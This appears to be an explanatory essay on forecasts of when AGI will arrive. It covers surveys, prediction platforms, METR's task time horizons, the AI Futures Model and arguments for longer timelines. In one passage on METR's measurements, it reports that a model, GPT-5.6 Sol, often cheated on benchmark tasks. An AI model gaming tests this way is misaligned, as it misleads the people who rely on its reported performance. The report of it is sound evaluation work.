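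*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised two objections. The first was that a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, so even a correct probability would not have been the chance of everything in the description. The second, more serious objection was that panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it both answer "30%".

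How wrong the reported figure was depends on how much the panel will agree in 2030. If all panelists will vote the same way, someone who sees a 23% chance of a unanimous "rapid" vote also expects an average share of 23%, so the two numbers are the same. If the panel will be divided, someone could be certain that 23% will vote "rapid" and that "rapid" will lose. An expected share of 23% allows at most a 46% chance that half the panel or more votes "rapid", because a 46% chance of a 50% share already produces an average of 23%. So if the answers were average expected shares, they are compatible with any chance from 0% to 46%. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not change its broader conclusion that most of the panel doubted the short timelines of AI company leaders.

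The wave 8 question still uses the panel as judge but asks for a probability, so the 80% can be read as one. The same critic also worries that the format of a question can change the answers, which applies to any survey of this kind. *A major flaw* points to a 2023 survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. An effect that large is possible only for events that some people consider extremely unlikely, and most panelists don't see AGI before 2100 that way. Wording could matter much more for the chance of AGI within a year or two.

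### Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone can register a forecast and change it at any time, and about 1,900 people have done so for the site's main AGI question. The crowd's median has moved back and forth by years:

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
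| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| 80,000 Hours, February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Not given |
| Metaculus, about July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The median moved later by more than three years in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 it had moved most of the way back. Prominent individual forecasters changed their forecasts in much the same way. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares people who have published at least two dated forecasts with similar definitions. Nearly all of those who changed their forecasts during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same news, or they may have been influencing one another. In either case, their forecasts should not count as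 independent evidence.

The site's main advantage is that it shows within weeks how a new system has affected opinion, whereas AI Impacts took almost two years to publish its latest survey. The disadvantage is that forecasters don't have to make their answers to different questions consistent. Around July 2026, the site's median date for a "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, was September 2027. On a separate question, the median gap between a weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one was 28 months. Adding these gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for general AI.

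Three things could explain this apparent contradiction. Adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and with long-tailed forecasts like these it tends to give too early a date. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so they may be a more enthusiastic subset. The general AI question also includes a robotics test that a superintelligent computer program might not immediately pass, which suggests that the November 2030 date is partly a forecast about robotics.

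### Two small teams

Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters that Lifland helped lead, has a stronger record than a typical crowd. Its widely cited AGI forecast is from January 2023, although the figures sometimes circulate with a 2026 date. Eight members gave average chances of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The milestone was an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. Members were told to follow the spirit of this definition, since an AI might still be recognizable as a machine in conversation long after it had become enormously useful.

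The group's year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2041, the mean of eight individual forecasts that ranged from 2034 to 2060. The median was 2038. Two members gave no year for a 90% chance because they thought a catastrophe could prevent AGI from ever arriving. The group also noted that its 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

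These forecasts are now nearly four years old, so they are weak evidence of what the members believe today. But comparing them with other superforecasters' forecasts shows that people with good general forecasting records can still disagree widely about AGI. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters with less interest in AI gave a 25% chance that AGI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by 2048. A few months later, Samotsvety's members gave more than twice that chance by about the same date. Samotsvety had studied AI more closely, but the team acknowledged that the members who chose to take part may have been those who already thought AI was important.

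Sentinel, a group that publishes regular forecasts of global risks, has the shortest timeline of the four. In spring 2026 it asked its forecasters when an AI would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. It listed five median years (2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050) and used the middle one, 2031, as its headline, after first publishing 2039 by mistake. The mean would have been about 2036. By November the group had moved to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). If the same five people answered and Sentinel again took the middle year, at least three of them must have moved to about 2028 or earlier.

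Sentinel's date is more than twenty years earlier than LEAP's 2050, even though its milestone is harder than LEAP's, which requires AI to beat strong professionals but not the best person alive. The definitions therefore can't explain the gap, and they make it look smaller than it is. Sentinel's assumption that nobody slows AI down explains some of the gap, and the six months between the two forecasts may explain some more. But even Sentinel's spring forecast, made around the same time as LEAP's, gave a date almost two decades earlier.

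### Can anyone score a forecast for 2050?

These groups earn their credibility on questions that are settled quickly. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But 2050 is nearly thirty times as far away as 300 days. Samotsvety likewise says that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that are settled within 12 months. Superforecasters have been weak on AI even in the short run. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), they underestimated the progress of the last 18 months by more than AI experts did.

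Short-run questions keep forecasters honest through scoring. A common method is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster truly believes the chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Exaggeration in either direction makes the expected score worse, so the best strategy is to report what one believes. After many questions, the scores also show who is overconfident.

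Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome, o, is known. If AGI arrives in 2029, everyone who forecast it will get a score soon afterwards. If it doesn't, a forecast of "40% by 2050" could stay unscored until 2050. The Metaculus question is scheduled to close in December 2199. Until the outcome is known, forecasters face no penalty for a careless forecast for 2050, and they can gain more from attention or from agreeing with their friends than from accuracy.

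Real-money markets also give unreliable probabilities for distant events, because money in the future is worth less than money now. At 5% interest, a guaranteed dollar at the end of 2050 is worth about 31 cents at the end of 2026. Suppose a contract pays a dollar on that later date if AGI has arrived. A trader who believes the chance is 40% should pay no more than about 12 cents, a price that could be misread as a 12% chance. Traders could also earn better returns on questions that settle this year, so few would bother to correct a bad price.

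Many of LEAP's questions have a version for 2027 or 2030, so the institute will be able to see which panelists were accurate and what they said about AGI. This is the best method available, but it assumes that people who forecast AI well over two years will also do so over twenty-five. Astral Codex Ten raises a similar question about AI forecasters. They now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but researchers don't yet know how their accuracy declines on other kinds. Like people, they have no outcomes for 2050 to learn from.

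A forecast that gives the probability of AGI arriving by each year can be tested a little every year, but the early tests are weak. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, another gave it 2%, and it doesn't arrive. Someone who had trusted them equally should trust the second only slightly more, by 52% to 48%, because both said AGI probably wouldn't arrive. The year 2030 will be a better test. If one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by then and another gives it 10%, someone who had trusted them equally should favor the second by 64% to 36% if AGI hasn't arrived, and the first by 83% to 17% if it has.

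## Why do some forecasters expect AGI within months or a few years?

The shortest timelines come from people who think that AI progress is already fast and that AI will soon make it faster. They point out that the tasks AI can complete have been getting longer at a fairly steady rate for years. If that rate continues, AI will soon be able to do a year's worth of a person's work. They add that using AI in AI research should produce better AI sooner, which will then speed up the research even more. A November 2026 report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to measure this feedback loop from inside the company, and it led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast to 2027.

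### How long a task can AI complete?

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their average successful time as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

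P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 80%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026: a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Together these imply a k of about 0.8, at which the model should complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 34% of 40-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

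### From three hours to a year

One way to turn the trend into a forecast is to ask when the 80% horizon will reach a year of work, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 3.1 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3.

If the horizon doubles every four months, this takes 37 months from April 2026, until May 2029. If it doubles every seven months, this takes 65 months, until September 2031.

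Both doubling times come from METR's data. METR originally estimated seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 version of the benchmark. METR's newer fit covers only the period since 2023 and gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Doubling times in that interval put a one-year horizon between December 2028 and April 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar speedup in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at roughly the same time as companies started to train models to reason at length and to rely more on reinforcement learning.

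The fast trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of the computing budget. Companies can multiply a small budget quickly, but not a large one.

METR's newest results, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show no sign of a slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the work week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the 80% horizon is probably between 4 and 10 hours, since Metavert found that recent models' 80% horizons are four to ten times shorter than their 50%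 horizons. Reaching 2,000 hours would then take 7.6 to 9 doublings, or 28 to 32 months, which puts the date between March and July 2029. If the work week is already an 80% horizon, the date is the summer of 2028. Only this last case differs much from the spring calculation.

Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, so the required horizon is much less certain than the current one. The table starts from a horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and uses different required horizons and growth rates.

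| Required 80% horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | August 2029 | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | September 2031 | May 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | August 2032 | December 2029 | July 2028 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in spring 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought Automated Coder (AC) would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, this change moves AC's forecast arrival forward by only about six months. The doubling time matters more, since shortening it from seven months to four brings the one-year horizon forward by more than two years.

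The last column shows growth that is faster than exponential. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon would then have no limit by August 2029, so the length AC requires would hardly matter. This could happen if AI learns general skills that help with tasks of any length, such as noticing and fixing its own mistakes. Todd lists this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* as one of several possible explanations for Anthropic's jump in early 2026, along with an unusually large training run and simple catching up. When METR compared possible curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fit the data much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The faster growth since then could be a single step up or the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper,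 and the data don't yet distinguish the two.

### Are the tasks like real work?

METR warns against reading its time horizon as a measure of what AI can do in a job. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR timed on them were new to each problem, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project. METR also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

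The measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also often cheated. METR (2026) calculated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and considered neither figure robust. The difference is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

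METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter more for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which requires good judgment about what to study, than for AC.

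Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed case that METR's benchmark misleads forecasters. It uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's benchmark gives lengths 41 and 33 times as long. A specialist can finish a task up to ten times faster than a newcomer, which explains only part of the gap.

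Starting from 16 minutes instead of several hours delays the forecast, but only to the early 2030s. Reaching 2,000 hours takes 12.9 doublings. Counting from October 2026, that would happen by January 2031 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by spring 2034 if it doubles every seven. Naam's second objection is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. This objection is more damaging to short timelines.

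OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. So AI seems to be getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones. Researchers also probably give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is.

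### How the AI Futures Model works

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that the drivers of progress will continue at the same rate. The AI Futures Project built its model to estimate what happens when AI changes that rate. The model has five main steps.

1. The model places AI systems on a scale of *effective compute*. This is the amount of computing it would take to train an equally capable system with a fixed set of older methods. Effective compute rises when companies use more chips and when researchers find more efficient methods.
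2. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute AC requires. The first version of the model did this by extrapolating the time horizon.
3. As AI approaches that level, it does more of the coding. Researchers can then set up experiments sooner and find better methods faster, although they still need chips to run the experiments.
4. AI's research taste improves as well. Better choices of experiment produce more progress from the same number of chips, and further improvement leads to SAR.
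5. AI then does the research that produces better AI. Progress keeps accelerating if those improvements outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ones, and slows down if they don't.

Not everyone expects the loop to become so powerful. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes some observers as expecting full automation and rapid acceleration, and others as seeing AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

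In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to carry out the second step. They were dissatisfied with time horizons because AC might not correspond to any particular length of task. Their preferred replacement is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If today's uplift is u, the uplift at AC is U and the doubling time is d, then AC arrives after

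d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today and 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. The result doesn't depend much on the uplift at AC, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence on it is poor. An earlier METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves AC to May 2029 and one of 4 moves it to September 2027. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the survey figure is very unlikely to be right if it means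 that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Code output is no better a measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

The other new input is revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the group extrapolated this trend to the revenue it would expect from a company that had just reached AC. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on things such as profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The group expected revenue growth to slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

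With Kokotajlo's estimates, the three methods gave similar dates. The group found this somewhat encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent because the same person estimated the inputs for all of them. The group also acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views.

Each member then uses their own judgment to adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. The table gives each member's adjusted median for AC.

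| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | None published | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | None published | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The August medians were only about two years apart, but the members differed far more about how late AC might arrive. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, Halstead's January 2050 and Lifland's October 2070. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

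### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest change to the group's forecasts came after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data that companies rarely share, including test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

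The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and the scores of newer, unreleased models account for the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. That share is more uncertain than the acceleration itself, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

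Staff reported much larger effects. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because employees gave them quickly in informal polls. But even if the 12 were accurate, it would not imply twelvefold progress. Suppose that half the time on a project goes to work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half goes to waiting for experiments. The whole project then speeds up by

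1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8.

So a large gain for individuals is compatible with METR's much smaller estimate for the company.

There are several reasons to doubt that estimate. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved overall. The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and that much of its progress came from catching up. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so catching up would raise the estimate even if the best AI were improving no faster. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

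Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says that both it and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. The doubling is therefore the judgment of well-informed outsiders, and readers have to decide how much to trust it.

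METR also looked for anything likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or chips, and found no significant bottleneck. It was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times as new information came in. The question matters for short timelines because a loop that has doubled the pace could still run out of an input it depends on.

### The forecast of November 10, 2026

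Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published the update that put SAR in 2027. They first converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-times speedup from AI alone. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. If progress is running at 2 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. With the same 80%, METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 give speedups of 1.2 and 2.1 times.

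The result surprised the group. In August, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The new estimate was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although the group had judged in August that events were running somewhat behind it. Others were less surprised. Zvi notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

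The group then forecast SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
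| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives two dates, the later of which allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The ECI-based method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI made no meaningful contribution until a year ago. Davidson's model, which assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, predicts superintelligence in about a year, and SAR must come before that.

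The February 2027 date needs the most caution. The AI Futures Model runs thousands of simulations with different inputs, and the group kept only the small share that matched the new estimate. This is a good way to correct the inputs if they were merely unusual, but if the model has the wrong structure, runs that match on one number may be wrong about everything else. Requiring runs to also show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because it excludes many runs in which AI was improving even faster.

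Most of the other methods depend on Anthropic's internal data or on what its staff say about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be. An error in METR's estimate or in the staff reports would affect several dates at once. But most of the simple methods don't account for AI speeding up research further, so they could give dates that are too late.

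The members shared a forecast of 2027 for SAR and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group cited METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change and called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent. It warned that its modeling might contain errors, but considered them very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It examined the model's inputs and structure to find out why the model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. Its August update had already listed several possible weaknesses, including the data shortages that Lifland allows for. Halstead suggested that AI's poor judgment or unreliable motives could limit its usefulness even as its technical skill improves.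 The group had also only just added to its forecasting model the time it takes to train a new AI model before an improvement can have any effect, and it suspected there might be similar omissions. Most of these weaknesses would make the forecasts too early.

### What the companies expect

Some AI companies have set public dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said in September 2026 that it had met its earlier goal of an "automated research intern". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given 2029 or 2030 as his date for AGI.

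Anthropic has given the earliest date. It predicted that "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true. METR's findings from October also make the prediction look unlikely, though they support short timelines in general. AI was still speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Amodei's best-known recent statements, including his September 2026 call for the industry to slow down, are about the pace of development rather than its end point.

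These dates refer to different things. OpenAI's is a target, and a company can set an ambitious target without believing it has at least a 50% chance of meeting it. The target is also for a system that does AI research, so meeting it would not necessarily mean that AI could do most other intellectual work. Research figures such as OpenAI's 46% are more useful to outsiders than a date because outsiders can check the trend against later figures.

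Google DeepMind's figures are the main counterexample to Anthropic's. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

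Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict this in an interview that The News International reported on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark deserves less weight than the report because he gave no measurement. Both could also be right. If each new advance takes more research than the last, a company might need increasing help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. In that case, the feedback loop would already exist at Google DeepMind without producing the acceleration that the shortest timelines require.

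## Why do others expect it to take decades?

Most people with longer timelines accept that AI is improving quickly. Some think today's systems lack abilities that nobody yet knows how to build. Others think AI research needs chips and data as much as it needs ideas, so faster coding won't speed it up for long. Many also argue that businesses take decades to reorganize around a new technology, even one that works well. Slow adoption mainly affects when AGI will change the economy, so someone can expect slow adoption and still think AGI will exist in 2027.

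### Is an essential ability missing?

The best-known evidence for this view is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It accompanied a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that adding more computing power and data to current systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. Academics made up 67% of respondents (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*). Only 19% worked for companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*), so the sample under-represents the people who see new systems first.

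The question was about a method and didn't mention a date. A respondent could think that scaling alone would fail and still expect someone to find the missing method within five years. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey three months earlier gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, which fits this reading.

Since March 2025, AI has become far better at reasoning. In 2026 it resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Naam mentions in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Results like this make it hard to argue that language models only recombine what they have read. But they don't show that the 76% were wrong, because companies made this progress partly by relying more on reinforcement learning. Companies were already using it when the survey ran, so this could count as either scaling a current method or adding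 a new one. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, just over half of researchers still said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but the two polls had different respondents and questions, so they don't show a trend.

The ability skeptics most often say AI lacks is *continual learning*, which means getting better at a job by doing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never played. Each student is sent away at the first mistake, and the next one starts with only written notes, which could never be good enough. Similarly, a model can pick up a user's preferences during a session but loses most of what it learned when the session ends. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of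 white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

Reliability is also a problem. Naam points out that in the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models completed without help only 86% of the company's shortest research tasks, those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project consists of ten such tasks, and one failure ruins it, the chance of success is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%. This is too pessimistic for an AI that notices its mistakes and tries again, but it shows why a high success rate on short tasks isn't enough for independent work. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart showing that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none of them entirely by itself.

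In spring 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI, told Patel that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years over the previous decade, such as mastery of complex games and then fluent language. The computing power used for training had grown about a thousandfold for each one. Besiroglu named three abilities that might still be needed: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and fully understanding images and sound. If AI needs all three and gains them at the old rate, that will take nine years, until 2034. But if each requires another thousandfold increase in computing power, all three require a billionfold increase, and Besiroglu thought the world could afford only another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold.

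Counting abilities like this is very imprecise, since nobody knows how many remain or whether each will be as hard as the last. Besiroglu offered a more useful test in the same conversation. He said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish an arbitrary new game from the online store Steam, one released too recently to appear in its training data. Ege Erdil, a leading skeptic of short timelines who was then Besiroglu's colleague, now expects some of the missing abilities to arrive soon. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027 and, by then, to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

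In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although he still thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He argues that AI doesn't need every human ability to do AI research, because many results in the field, as in mathematics, can be checked by a computer. For example, a computer can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. AI could therefore become an excellent AI researcher while it is still a poor video editor, and then discover how to build systems that learn on the job. Patel thinks this could produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

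Cindy Wu, a critic Patel quotes, objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game. Patel answers that real advances improve results on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images too. But METR's November results, in which models failed to design any useful new tests of AI, support Wu's objection.

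Progress in 2026 has therefore greatly weakened the claim that AI can't reason, but has left the claims about continual learning and reliability mostly intact. How long those two problems delay AGI depends on whether AI can do the research needed to solve them.

### Would faster coding be enough?

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI could do this research without far more chips and data. His median for full automation is 2040, much earlier than it used to be. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, he expected that AI would need 40 years before it could do 99% of fully remote jobs, while Kokotajlo said 4 years. By spring 2025, Erdil's estimate for all remote work was around 2045.

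He explained that forecast in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), and much of the argument rests on revenue. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. AI that could do all of them should earn roughly that much. In 2024 the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips, which Erdil treats as a rough measure of the industry's size. Growing from one figure to the other takes

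log₂(20,000 / 100) ≈ 7.6 doublings,

or about eight years at one doubling a year.

Erdil thinks growth will slow before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 25% longer than the one before, 7.6 doublings take about 18 years, compared with 7.6 years at a steady pace. Erdil gave only a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years.

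He gets a similar date by comparing chips with brains. He assumes a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or nearly 10²⁵ for all of humanity. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹, roughly 1/2,000 of humanity's total. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times humanity's total by 2045.

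This comparison assumes that AI will need at least as much computing as a person to do the same work. Erdil bases this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless are often the hardest for computers, because evolution has made the brain very efficient at them. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks like researching a report online. If this pattern holds, the last tasks AI learns will also need the most computing. The calculation probably gives too late a date for remote work, though, because most people don't do remote jobs, and AI could replace those who do without matching the computing power of everyone's brain.

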